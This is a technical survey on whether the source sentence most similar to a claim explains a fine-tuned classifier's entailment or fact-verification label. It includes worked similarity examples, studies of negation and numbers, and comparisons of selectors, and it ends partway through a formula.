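# The most similar source sentence as an explanation of a fine-tuned language model's classification

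## Labels, source texts and the sentences offered as reasons

Software that checks a claim against a document usually reports whether the document supports the claim, refutes it, or doesn't settle it. This verdict comes from a classifier, here a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text) that takes the document and the claim together and outputs one label from a fixed list. A label alone gives the user little information, so some systems also show a sentence from the document. A simple way to pick that sentence is to score every sentence in the document for similarity to the claim and take the highest-scoring one. A user who sees this most similar sentence under the word "refuted" may well assume that the classifier refuted the claim because of it. That will sometimes be true, but the procedure doesn't ensure it.

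### Two tasks, one kind of judgement

Researchers study this judgement in two tasks. The older is natural language inference (NLI), also called textual entailment. An NLI classifier receives a premise (the source text) and a hypothesis (the claim) and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A premise entails a hypothesis if someone who read the premise would normally conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true, which is a looser standard than logical proof.

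Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built an influential dataset for the task, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), out of photo captions. Crowd workers saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave these samples:

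- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The finished corpus holds 570,152 such pairs. Its labels depend partly on convention. A report that a boat sank in the Pacific contradicts a report that a boat sank in the Atlantic only if both are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues used captions partly so that both sentences would describe one scene, but people still disagreed about some labels. When five people labelled each of about 57,000 pairs, at least three agreed on 98% of the pairs, but all five agreed on only 58%.

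Fact verification applies the same judgement to factual claims and longer sources. For the dataset that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, introduced, annotators wrote 185,445 claims by extracting and altering information from Wikipedia. In a separate round, annotators labelled each claim against the opening sections of Wikipedia pages. The labels are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information":

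- Supported: "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." One Wikipedia sentence places the riots in Los Angeles County, and a sentence on another page gives that county as the most populous.
- Refuted: "Fiji's largest island is Kauai." Wikipedia describes Kauai as the oldest Hawaiian island.
- Not enough information: "Shakira is Canadian." Wikipedia introduces Shakira as a Colombian singer, but a person can hold two citizenships, so the guidance to annotators was not to treat that as a refutation.

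A full FEVER system must also find the right pages. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes the goal as returning "supported" or "refuted" with evidence, or "not enough information" without it. In the simpler setting considered here, the source text is given. Entailment then roughly corresponds to supported, contradiction to refuted, and neutral to not enough information, so "source text" and "claim" can describe the inputs to both tasks.

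### What fine-tuning leaves out

A fine-tuned classifier learns in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns of language from unlabelled text. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, did this largely by filling in hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on labelled examples of a single task. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) showed in *BERT* that "just one additional output layer" was enough to adapt the model to tasks such as language inference. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025) illustrates this with a BERT model and one added layer that sorts sentences into fake and non-fake news.

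Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, write such a classifier as two functions, one applied to the output of the other:

F(x) = f_task(f_enc(x))

Here x is the input text, which for these tasks contains both the source text and the claim. The encoder f_enc turns x into a numerical representation, and the output layer f_task turns that representation into one score per label. The predicted label is the one with the highest score. A further step can rescale the scores into probabilities. For fact verification, the classifier therefore outputs only three numbers, none of which refers to a sentence.

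Training does not determine which part of the source text a classifier relies on. Each training example contains a source text, a claim and the correct label, and training adjusts the model's weights so that the correct label scores higher. If two classifiers reach the same labels from different parts of the text, training treats them as equally good. It also rewards a classifier that barely uses the source text. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, describe an earlier experiment in which a network saw only the claims from SNLI, without the premises, and still chose the right label 67% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. The network could use words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" as clues because they appeared mostly in contradictions. A user who saw only the labels could not have known that the network had never seen the premises.

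A model's owner could in principle look for the reasons for a classification in the network's weights, but this is hard in practice. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the complexity of the architecture.

Fine-tuning is still usually the most accurate way to get a classifier, though it is no longer the only one. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the predictor in each of 24 published papers with a general model that answers a written question without any task-specific training. The general model matched or beat the original predictor on 12 of 46 test sets. On INLI, an inference task with four labels, it scored 76.8%, compared with 92.4% for the original method. It returns only a probability for each option, so switching to it wouldn't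 supply the missing reasons.

### Copying a reason or writing one

The two usual ways to supply a reason for a label are to copy part of the input, called an extractive rationale, and to have a language model write a reason in its own words, called a generated explanation. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of human-written or human-marked explanations, shows both for the same pair of sentences. The source text is "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track", the claim is "A white race dog runs around his yard", and the label is contradiction.

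An extractive rationale for this label consists of words highlighted in the two sentences or, if the unit is a sentence, the whole source sentence. The written explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

The written version includes the step that connects the evidence to the label, which appears nowhere in the input. The copied version leaves the reader to work out that step. The omission doesn't matter in the example with a dog and a track, but it might matter a good deal with a clinical trial. However, a model that can add facts that aren't in the input, such as the one about race tracks, may add false ones.

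The vocabulary isn't settled. Wiegreffe and Marasović prefer "highlight" to "extractive rationale", following other researchers who object that "rationale" suggests a human-like intention behind the selection. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) also uses "highlight", and treats the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer as a separate form of explanation.

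### What people were asked to mark

The word "rationale" entered text classification as a name for text that a person marks as the reason for a label. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had an annotator highlight phrases in film reviews that gave reasons to see or not see the film. The annotator had to mark enough phrases to be convincing but did not need to find them all. To improve training, they gave the learning algorithm these highlights as an indication of which words mattered. With the largest training set, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%.

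In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a model to produce rationales without any human-marked reasons in the training data. One network selects words from the input, and a second makes its prediction from those words alone. Training penalises wrong predictions and long or scattered selections, so the selected text should be short, coherent and sufficient for the prediction. In their example, the rationale for a beer review's five-star rating for looks is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

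They tested the selections against beer reviews in which people had tagged each sentence with the aspect it covered. For appearance, about 96% of the selected words fell in sentences on that aspect, against 81% for a method based on attention weights, the weights a network gives to different words as it processes them. This is a test of subject matter. A sentence about a beer's colour counts as a hit whether or not it justifies five stars. (The beer review dataset has since been retracted, and Wiegreffe and Marasović leave it out of their review for that reason.)

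Datasets with human-marked reasons for inference and fact verification followed in 2018, with stricter instructions for annotators. FEVER's annotators had to select enough evidence that a person "given only the selected sentences" would have strong reason to believe the claim, or stronger reason to disbelieve it. They were not allowed to fill gaps from their own knowledge. For 16.82% of the claims, including one about the Rodney King riots, they had to combine evidence from several sentences.

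For e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues added explanations to the SNLI pairs. Annotators saw both sentences and the label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and then wrote a reason using at least half of those words. They had to highlight at least one word in the source text for entailment pairs, and at least one in each sentence for contradiction pairs. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the claim.

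FEVER has a similar rule, under which claims labelled "not enough information" come with no evidence. Examples with the third label therefore have no human-marked passage in the source text in either dataset, but a procedure that always returns the most similar sentence will still return a sentence for them.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven datasets with human rationales into one benchmark, including e-SNLI and the supported and refuted claims from FEVER. Some of the original annotators had marked all the evidence and others only enough to justify the label, so the ERASER team collected fuller markings for several datasets. Annotators agreed fairly well on what to mark. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 for e-SNLI and 0.85 for a sample of 24 FEVER documents.

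But high agreement within a dataset doesn't mean that all datasets record the same thing. Wiegreffe and Marasović found that annotators for some datasets had instructions to select words "supporting" or "determining" the label, while others had instructions to select words that were "useful" or "relevant". A sentence can be relevant without being enough to determine the label. For example, the sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer is relevant to whether she is Canadian, but FEVER's annotators had instructions not to count it as enough to decide the label.

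### Why a similarity score is attractive

Human-marked reasons take a lot of work to collect. In the film review study, marking rationales along with the label took three of the four annotators roughly twice as long as labelling alone, and the fourth more than four times as long. The e-SNLI explanations needed 6,325 workers, and a manual check of 1,000 explanations still found an error rate of 9.62% overall and 19.55% for entailment. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, says the drawback of training a model to write explanations is that the annotations "may be hard to collect".

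Lei and colleagues showed that extraction can avoid that expense, but their method requires training a special pair of networks. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, instead take an existing classifier and search each input for a small set of words that is enough to produce the classifier's prediction. This requires access to the classifier's gradients, which describe how its output changes when the input changes slightly, and a separate optimisation run for every explanation.

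To pick the most similar sentence, a selector separate from the classifier computes a similarity score for each source sentence and keeps the highest-scoring one. This requires no annotated reasons or retraining, and it works even when the classifier's interface returns only the label. The baseline system that Thorne and colleagues built for FEVER also ranked sentences by their similarity to the claim, but it did so to find evidence for the classifier to use, before any label existed.

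The other advantage is that the sentence is copied from the source, so it cannot contain invented text, and a doubtful user can find it there and read the surrounding text. People do seem to want to see the evidence. In a fact-checking study that Sun describes, participants had to decide whether to accept a model's verdict and could click to reveal two passages of evidence. Of these participants, 64% opened both passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The study used whole passages, so it supports showing evidence in general but doesn't establish how well a single sentence would work.

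Selecting the most similar sentence takes little computation because it doesn't involve the classifier. The selector compares only the claim and each source sentence, so it would return the same sentence whichever label the classifier had chosen.

### Same subject, support, reliance

Suppose a classifier labels "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted, and the screen shows "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer." That sentence raises three separate questions.

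Is it on the same subject as the claim? Yes, and this is the question that a similarity score comes closest to answering.

A sentence supports a label if a careful reader could justify the label from it. The sentence about Shakira does not meet FEVER's standard, because it does not rule out that she also holds Canadian citizenship. A reader with a more relaxed standard might accept it, so whether it supports the label depends on the rule for evidence as well as on the wording.

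A classifier relies on a sentence if changing or removing the sentence would change the label or the classifier's confidence in it. Testing this requires altering the input and running the classifier again, because reading the sentence cannot show whether the classifier relied on it. The label might turn out to depend on another sentence, or on the wording of the claim alone. The test is needed even for a sentence that human annotators would have chosen, because, as DeYoung and colleagues point out, agreement with human rationales does not establish that the model used them.

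## How the most similar sentence is selected

The selection takes four steps:

1. Split the source text into sentences.
2. Turn the claim and each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length.
3. Compute the similarity between the claim's vector and each sentence's vector.
4. Return the sentence with the highest similarity.

The usual measure in step 3 is cosine similarity. For a claim with vector c and a source sentence with vector s, it is

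cos(c, s) = (c · s) / (‖c‖ ‖s‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding entries. ‖c‖ is the length of c, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by both lengths makes the score depend only on the vectors' directions, so a sentence doesn't score higher merely because it has more words. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It can be as low as −1 if the vectors have negative entries.

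Selecting the most similar sentence is done with standard search technology. The documentation of Sentence Transformers, an open-source library, includes a short program that encodes nine sentences and prints the five with the highest cosine similarity to a query. To explain a label, a developer only has to use the claim as the query and keep the top result.

### A worked example

The simplest vector has one entry for each word in the vocabulary and records how often that word occurs. For example, the claim "The museum was free to enter in May." might be compared with a source text of three sentences. If we ignore capitals and punctuation, the claim and the three sentences each contain eight words, with no repeats. Every vector therefore has length √8, the denominator is always 8, and the numerator is the number of words the sentence shares with the claim.

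| Source sentence | Shared words | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (1) "The museum was free to enter in April." | the, museum, was, free, to, enter, in | 7/8 |
| (2) "From May it charged every visitor five pounds." | may | 1/8 |
| (3) "The museum is open from nine to five." | the, museum, to | 3/8 |

The selector returns sentence 1, although sentence 2 refutes the claim. Sentence 2 ranks last, below the sentence about opening hours. Sentence 1 ranks first because it differs from the claim in only one word, and the calculation treats that word like any other, even though the answer depends on it. A classifier that read all three sentences could correctly output "refuted", and the user would then see a sentence about free entry under that label.

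A neural encoder will produce different similarity scores and might rank the sentences differently. The example shows what can go wrong when sentences share wording, but not how often this happens.

Splitting the text into sentences also separates each sentence from its context. Sentence 2 refutes the claim only if "it" is the museum, which a reader learns from sentence 1. Larger units would keep such context, but they also lower the score by including irrelevant text. *LMLineage* (2026), which traces sentences written by a language model back to its inputs, compared each sentence with whole documents and with short windows of text. The mean cosine was 0.02 for whole documents and 0.21 for windows, largely because whole documents contained menus and other page clutter that outweighed the relevant passage.

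### Weighting the words

Word counts give "the" as much weight as "May". TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects for this by multiplying each count by a weight that is larger for rarer words. A common version of the weight is

idf(t) = 1 + ln(N / n)

where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word t. If the three museum sentences are the whole collection, "museum" gets a weight of 1.41 and "free" a weight of 2.10. The cosines become 0.84, 0.15 and 0.23. Sentence 2 has gained a little on sentence 3, but sentence 1 is still far ahead.

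BM25, a ranking formula from search engines, adds up a score for every word t of the claim:

BM25(c, s) = Σ idf(t) · f(t, s)(k + 1) / (f(t, s) + k(1 − b + b|s|/L))

Here f(t, s) is the number of times the word occurs in the sentence, |s| is the sentence's length and L is the average sentence length. The constant k limits how much repeating a word raises the score, and b controls the correction for length. In the museum text no word repeats and all sentences are equally long, so the fraction equals 1 for every shared word. The BM25 score is then the sum of the shared words' weights, and sentence 1 again has the highest score.

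These methods are old and take little compute, but they can outperform some language models. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) tested how well BM25 could find the source passage for each of 1,375 answers about scientific articles. BM25 ranked the right passage first in 68.6% of cases. The best language model did so in 76.1%, and the weakest in about 51%.

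The same work also measured word overlap between scientific claims and their evidence, defined as the share of all distinct words in the two texts that appear in both. The average was 0.064 for supporting evidence and 0.055 for refuting evidence. A selector that ranks by overlap would therefore be about as likely to return a passage that refutes the claim as one that supports it.

### Encoders that compare meaning

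Word matching fails on paraphrase. "Admission cost nothing in May" means almost the same as the museum claim but shares only "in" and "May" with it. Its word-count cosine is 0.32, lower than the score for the opening hours.

A sentence encoder is a neural network that developers have trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. An example in Sentence Transformers' *Quickstart* uses an encoder that turns each text into 1,024 numbers. The query is "Which planet is known as the Red Planet?" and the scores are:

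- 0.61 for "Mars gets its reddish color from iron minerals in its soil."
- 0.44 for "Jupiter is the largest planet in our solar system."
- 0.19 for a sentence about photosynthesis.

The sentence about Mars shares no words with the query, while the one about Jupiter shares three, so a selector that counts shared words would have picked the one about Jupiter.

Developers have to match the encoder to the task. Some encoders suit pairs of texts that are similar in length and content, and others suit a short question and a long passage that answers it. A claim and a source sentence are usually similar in length and content, so they fit the first type.

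A sentence encoder processes the claim and each source sentence separately, while a cross-encoder reads the two together and outputs a score for the pair. According to Sentence Transformers' *Retrieve & Re-Rank*, cross-encoders are more accurate but too slow for thousands or millions of pairs, so search systems typically use a faster method to find about 100 candidates and a cross-encoder to reorder them. A single source text is often short enough for a cross-encoder to score every sentence. The documentation includes a script that uses one to score every paragraph of the Wikipedia article on Europe.

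Other encoders keep a vector for every token (a word or part of a word). For each token of the query, the system finds the best match in the sentence, then adds up the scores of these matches. This preserves detail that a single vector loses, but relevant and irrelevant sentences can still get close scores. For the question "What is the capital of France?", the *Quickstart* example scores the sentence about Paris and France 9.11 and the one about Berlin and Germany 8.88.

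Some selectors combine several of these signals. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) uses a sum with hand-set weights: 0.40 for word overlap, 0.45 for the cosine from a sentence encoder, and 0.15 for task-specific signals, such as whether the sentence cites the passage. The score is a diagnostic for matching sentences to passages and is not presented as a general measure of support.

### The classifier's own hidden states

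All of these selectors are separate from the classifier. The vectors can also come from the classifier's own hidden states, the numbers that its layers compute on the way to the label. Researchers use both sources in related problems. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), which is about comparing several answers from one model, distinguishes between cosines computed from the generating model's hidden states and cosines computed with an external encoder.

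*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) describes a way to compare texts using a model's internal representations. It averages the output of an intermediate layer over the positions in each text to get one vector per text, then compares the vectors by cosine similarity. The paper aimed to link a model's predictions to examples in its training data, but the same calculation works for a claim and a source sentence. The choice of layer can change how the source sentences rank.

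Vectors from the classifier itself may not give a better explanation of its classifications. *Sentence Embeddings. Cross-encoders and Re-ranking* explains that a cross-encoder has an internal vector just before its output layer, but developers don't use it for similarity search because training has shaped it for classification. A fine-tuned classifier that reads the source text and the claim together has the same design, so two sentences might get similar vectors because they support the same label, even if they have little else in common.

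The result also depends on how the developer obtains the vectors. If each sentence goes through the network alone, its vector reflects only that sentence. If the vectors come from the run that produced the label, each one also reflects the surrounding text and the claim.

### Choosing the query

A classifier's output is a single word such as "refuted", which resembles nothing in the source text, so the selector has to compare the claim with the source. In question answering, the output is often a full sentence, so a selector can compare the output itself with the source.

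A developer could add the label to the claim. With word counts, this doesn't change the order of the sentences in the museum example, because the extra word "refuted" lengthens the query vector from √8 to 3 and lowers all three scores by the same 6%. With a neural encoder the order might change, but there is no particular reason to expect an encoder trained on similarity to rank sentences that contradict the claim higher.

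A more principled way to use the label is to rank sentences by inference instead of similarity. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) run an NLI model on the claim and each candidate sentence, then rank the sentences once by their "entails" scores and once by their "contradicts" scores. To choose between the rankings, they take the top two sentences from each, join them into two short texts with the groups in opposite orders, and score both texts with the model. They use the ranking for the label with the higher average score. A system that already has a label from its classifier could use the matching ranking directly. For the museum claim, a good inference model should rank sentence 2 higher, provided it can identify what "it" refers to.

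Using an inference model hasn't been a clear improvement in practice. Alt and colleagues found that it ranked evidence less well than cosine similarity did. In *Where did you get that?* (2025), three analysts examined the source sentences that an embedding method and an inference model chose for 30 summary sentences, and they also judged the embedding method better. Because the summaries were written by people, this mostly tested how well the methods find where a statement came from, and it provides little evidence about refuted claims.

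The analysts' ratings also improved when each method could return three sentences instead of one. The three sentences with the highest cosine similarity to the claim may all state the same fact, so Alt and colleagues tried an incremental variant. It first picks the most similar sentence, then averages each remaining candidate's vector with the vectors already chosen and selects the candidate whose average is closest to the claim.

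### Setting a minimum score

The procedure always selects the highest-scoring sentence, even when the source text is unrelated to the claim. In a Sentence Transformers example program that searches nine sentences, the query "How can we address climate change challenges?" has three sensible matches. The fourth and fifth results are about machine learning, with cosine similarities of 0.042 and 0.041. If the source had contained only those two sentences, the procedure would have selected the one that scored 0.042.

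The system could avoid poor matches by showing nothing that scores below a minimum, but it's hard to choose that minimum. A cutoff of 0.4 would remove the machine-learning sentences, but also the best climate match, a sentence about global warming that scores 0.376. In the Red Planet example, which uses a different encoder, the same cutoff would keep the sentence about Jupiter.

Real evidence can also score low. *ReGround* (2026) links peer reviewers' comments to the parts of a paper they concern. The average cosine similarity of these pairs was only 0.377, so a cutoff of 0.5 would presumably hide much of the real evidence.

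Word-matching scores are even lower when a language model has paraphrased the source. In the *LMLineage* tests, a score based on character edits averaged about 0.05 and one based on BM25 averaged about 0.03. Published cutoffs for detecting plagiarism and near-duplicates are around 0.51 and 0.80, and nearly all of the 71 sentences scored below them.

A developer can choose the cutoff by testing values on annotated examples from the same kind of text, but this loses part of the advantage of a method that needs no annotation. Even a well-chosen cutoff helps only with unrelated sentences. In the museum example, any cutoff between 1/8 and 7/8 keeps sentence 1 and excludes the sentence that refutes the claim.

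### Selection before or after the label

In the systems described so far, the classifier processes the whole source text, and the selector then chooses a sentence to display. The selector needs to run second only if it uses the label.

The order of selection and classification matters in a select-then-predict design, where the classifier receives only what the selector chose, because the selection can change the label. Given only sentence 1 of the museum text, the classifier would have the information about April but no good basis for answering "refuted". Selection after classification can't cause that error, because the classifier has already processed the whole text.

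### The Liège comparison of selectors

Pirenne, Mokeddem and colleagues at the University of Liège compared several kinds of selector on the same data in *Exploration of Closed-Domain Question Answering Explainability Methods With a Sentence-Level Rationale Dataset*. They started from an existing collection of questions, each with a context passage and a full-sentence answer. They removed or repaired items whose answer was wrong or was not based strictly on the context, leaving 1,595. They then marked the context sentences needed to produce each answer. If a needed sentence referred to something only by a pronoun, they also marked the nearest sentence that explained the pronoun. The average context had 7.68 sentences, of which 2.02 were marked.

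Their score is intersection over union (IoU), computed in characters:

IoU = (characters in sentences both selected and marked) / (characters in sentences selected or marked)

A perfect selection scores 1 and a selection with no marked sentence scores 0. The measure can overstate how good a selection is. Under the team's rule about pronouns, an annotator of the museum text would mark both sentence 2 and sentence 1, because sentence 1 explains what "it" refers to. A selector that returned only sentence 1 would then score 38/84, or 0.45, even though it missed the sentence that refutes the claim.

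The team compared four kinds of selector. TF-IDF and sentence encoders used the answer alone as the query and kept either the top-scoring sentences or all sentences above a cutoff. Trained selectors were language models fine-tuned on the marked data to classify each sentence as part of the rationale or not. Their input was the sentence with its immediate neighbours, the question and the answer. The attention method used the Gemma model's attention weights, averaged over the words of the answer and then over each context sentence. The team used 80% of the items for training, 10% for choosing settings and the remaining 10% for the final scores.

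| Selector | IoU |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF, top sentence | 0.64 |
| TF-IDF, cutoff 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Sentence-BERT encoder, top sentence | 0.61 |
| Sentence-BERT encoder, cutoff 0.68 | 0.54 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral encoder, top sentence | 0.65 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral encoder, cutoff 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Trained selector, DistilBERT | 0.64 |
| Trained selector, RoBERTa | 0.75 |
| Trained selector, Gemma | 0.79 |
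| Attention, with the reference answer | 0.74 to 0.76 |
| Attention, with an answer the model wrote | 0.53 to 0.61 |

The margins of error are about ±0.05, so TF-IDF and the better encoder are effectively tied, even though that encoder has about seven billion parameters and TF-IDF has none. The answers probably reuse much of the context's wording, which would favour word matching. The two larger trained selectors did clearly better than the similarity methods, but they needed human-marked sentences, which a similarity score is supposed to make unnecessary. The best cutoffs also differ widely, from 0.25 for TF-IDF to 0.72 for the larger encoder.

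Pirenne and colleagues grouped the items by context length, from one to three sentences up to eleven or more, and found that every method scored lower as the context grew longer. The attention method seemed to decline least. On very short contexts, the similarity methods' scores levelled off at around 0.7, probably because a method that returns one sentence can't recover a two-sentence rationale. The longest context in the study had 75 sentences, so a contract or a clinical report could be harder than anything the team tested.

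The results apply only partly to fact verification because the team had removed wrong answers, so the selectors were never tested on finding the sentence that refutes a statement. The team members were also the only annotators, and they acknowledge that nobody independently reviewed their annotations.

### Closest-embedding matching in SAFE

The SAFE system links each sentence of a generated answer to a quote from the answer's source documents. *Think Before You Attribute* (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2025), the first version of the paper on SAFE, tested the simplest form of matching, which encodes the sentence and all available quotes and returns the closest quote. The quotes could be longer than a sentence, and each answer had only three to five of them in the WebGLM-QA dataset and one to twelve in HAGRID.

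The closest quote was the correct result for 54.65% of test sentences in WebGLM-QA and 54.24% in HAGRID. In a version of HAGRID that the researchers cleaned by hand, it was correct for 70.91%. Much of the difference comes from sentences in the data with missing or superfluous references.

Those figures understate how well the matching works. The method always returns exactly one quote, so it is always wrong on sentences that need no reference or more than one. Sentences with exactly one reference make up about 63% of WebGLM-QA, 71% of HAGRID and 84% of the cleaned version, and these are the maximum accuracies for any method that returns one quote. Dividing the actual accuracies by these maximums suggests that the closest quote was right for roughly 86%, 77% and 84% of the sentences with exactly one reference.

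Batista and colleagues added a step that predicts whether a generated sentence needs no quote, one or several, based on features such as its length and readability. Combined with closest-quote matching, this step raised accuracy to 74.87% on the cleaned data but only to 56.34% on WebGLM-QA and 54.82% on HAGRID. The prediction uses only the generated sentence, so it can't detect that the source contains nothing relevant. When ChatGPT produced a partly invented summary of a research paper, the system still found a quote for every invented sentence. For example, it matched an invented sentence about a "beauty contest" game to a passage about training a model on human judgements.

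Another test of the system used medical advice. GPT-4o had told a user not to exceed 4,000 mg of paracetamol in 24 hours. The closest passage in a leaflet from a Scottish health board gave the same limit. The closest passage in the Portuguese leaflet for the brand the user had asked about set the maximum at 3,000 mg. The system found the relevant passage in both leaflets, even across languages, but the Scottish passage confirmed the advice and the Portuguese one contradicted it.

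## Whether the selected sentence supports the label

Whether a sentence supports a label depends on what a careful reader could conclude from it. Alt and colleagues define this formally for sets of sentences. A set P is sufficient for a claim c if

some E ⊆ P satisfies E ⇒ c or E ⇒ ¬c

Here ¬c is the negation of the claim, and the arrow means that someone who read E could confidently draw that conclusion. When a system displays one sentence, that sentence alone must be sufficient for a conclusion that matches the displayed label.

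Unlike support, cosine similarity is the same whichever of the two sentences is the claim. "Two dogs are running through a field" supports "There are animals outdoors", but a reader who knows only that there are animals outdoors can't conclude that any of them are dogs. A sentence can also closely resemble a claim and contradict it, so a high cosine similarity is compatible with either label.

Even a more logical measure of similarity wouldn't measure support. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (Heldring and Torres, 2026) compares arguments by their premises and by what their conclusions imply, ignoring wording and topic. To compare two conclusions, it divides the number of logical consequences they share by the number of distinct consequences they have in total. By this method, "The earth is round" has one consequence (itself) and "The earth is round and blue" has four: round, blue,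 round or blue, and both. Their similarity is therefore 1/4 in either direction, although only the longer sentence supports the other. "The earth is not round" shares no consequence with "The earth is round", so it scores 0, the same as an unrelated sentence. A selector that used this measure would almost never return a refutation.

### Negation

Sentence encoders usually err by placing a sentence close to its negation. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used MPNet, a popular encoder, to compare "Global warming is real" with other sentences. "Global warming is a hoax" scored as more similar (0.81) than "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78).

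The harm from an encoder's insensitivity to negation depends on the label. Under "refuted", the hoax sentence is the right one to show, and the encoder will easily select it because it closely resembles the claim. Under "supported", the same encoder may select a sentence that denies the claim, if the source contains one.

Truong and colleagues trained the MPNet encoder further on 248,000 examples, which moved each sentence closer to a hedged version of itself and further from its negation. The hoax sentence's similarity fell to 0.39, and the "no doubt" sentence's rose to 0.85. The average score on four negation benchmarks rose from 32.1 to 54.2, but the score for general retrieval fell from 43.1 to 35.8. An encoder like this should be better at finding evidence for the label "supported", but worse for "refuted", because it ranks refuting sentences lower.

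NevIR, a benchmark for search systems, tests negation with pairs of passages that are nearly identical except for a negation. Each pair comes with two queries, one for each passage, and a system has to rank the right passage first for both. Guessing gets 25% of pairs right. A system that ignores the negation does worse than guessing, because it puts the same passage first both times. Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, tested old and new systems:

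| System | Pairs with both queries right |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 2.0% |
| MPNet sentence encoder | 8.1% |
| GritLM-7B, the best sentence encoder | 39.0% |
| DeBERTa inference model | 30.2% |
| Jina reranker, the best cross-encoder | 65.2% |
| o3-mini, ranking both passages together | 77.3% |

People order all of the NevIR pairs correctly. The best systems read the query and the passage together. *Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap when the NevIR passages are ranked within full lists of search results. A mix of three search methods ordered 10.8% of the pairs correctly. When a 14-billion-parameter language model graded the top 20 results, the figure rose to 59.0%.

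The newest of these studies, *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to edit documents so that each supported the opposite of one of its original statements. When an edit changed less than 2% of the text, two recent encoders scored the original higher in 58% and 56% of pairs, which is close to chance. BM25 scored the original higher in 84%. The edits may have removed words that matched the query, and the queries were general topics for which neither version was the correct answer, so this result doesn't show that BM25 understands negation.

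The encoders' poor record comes partly from how people write. A reversal often changes one word, while a paraphrase replaces most of them. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested nine encoder set-ups on texts Frias wrote, in which natural reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original and faithful rewrites about 6%. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two strongest set-ups scored a random paraphrase higher than a random reversal 79% to 90% of the time, where chance is 50%. These figures are rough because each task had only ten pairs of each kind, but they suggest that a reversal does lower a good encoder's score and that differences in wording usually affect the score more.

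### Numbers and dates

Take the claim "The town had 1,200 residents in 2010" and a source text with two relevant sentences:

- "The town had 1,200 residents in 2000."
- "The town had 1,400 residents in 2010."

Two source sentences each share six of their seven words with the claim, so both have a cosine similarity of 6/7 to it when sentences are represented by word counts. Only the sentence about 2010 refutes the claim. The selector would have to break the tie arbitrarily.

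A neural encoder will break the tie, but it won't reliably rank the right sentence first. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 encoders on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, here 20% and 5%. The encoders placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, and 50% of the time for four-digit numbers. The test left out dates, so it is only indirect evidence about years. According to *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), the similarity between two encoded numbers often depends more on shared digits or word fragments than on how close the values are. Numerical closeness mattered more than both measures of spelling for only five of the encoders in that study.

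*MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) tested factual changes on real text. Banerjee and Usbeck took pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit that reversed the verdict on some claim. They paraphrased one sentence by translating it into German and back, used the paraphrase as the query, and checked whether the contradicting sentence ranked above the original. Cosine similarity ranked the contradicting sentence higher for 1.2% of 3,932 queries. The edit changed a number in 61% of the queries, changed a name in 21%, and added or removed a negation in only 1%.

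This test is harsher than most source texts would provide, because the source always contains both a close paraphrase of the query and a sentence that contradicts it. A text that refutes a claim usually doesn't also assert it, so the contradicting sentence may well be the most similar one. The result matters more for texts that quote a view before rejecting it, or that report an old figure and then correct it.

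Banerjee and Usbeck propose adding a trained measure of conflict to the cosine:

F(q, d) = cos(q, d) + αK(q, d)

K(q, d) = (1/n) Σ a_q a_d ‖v_q − v_d‖²

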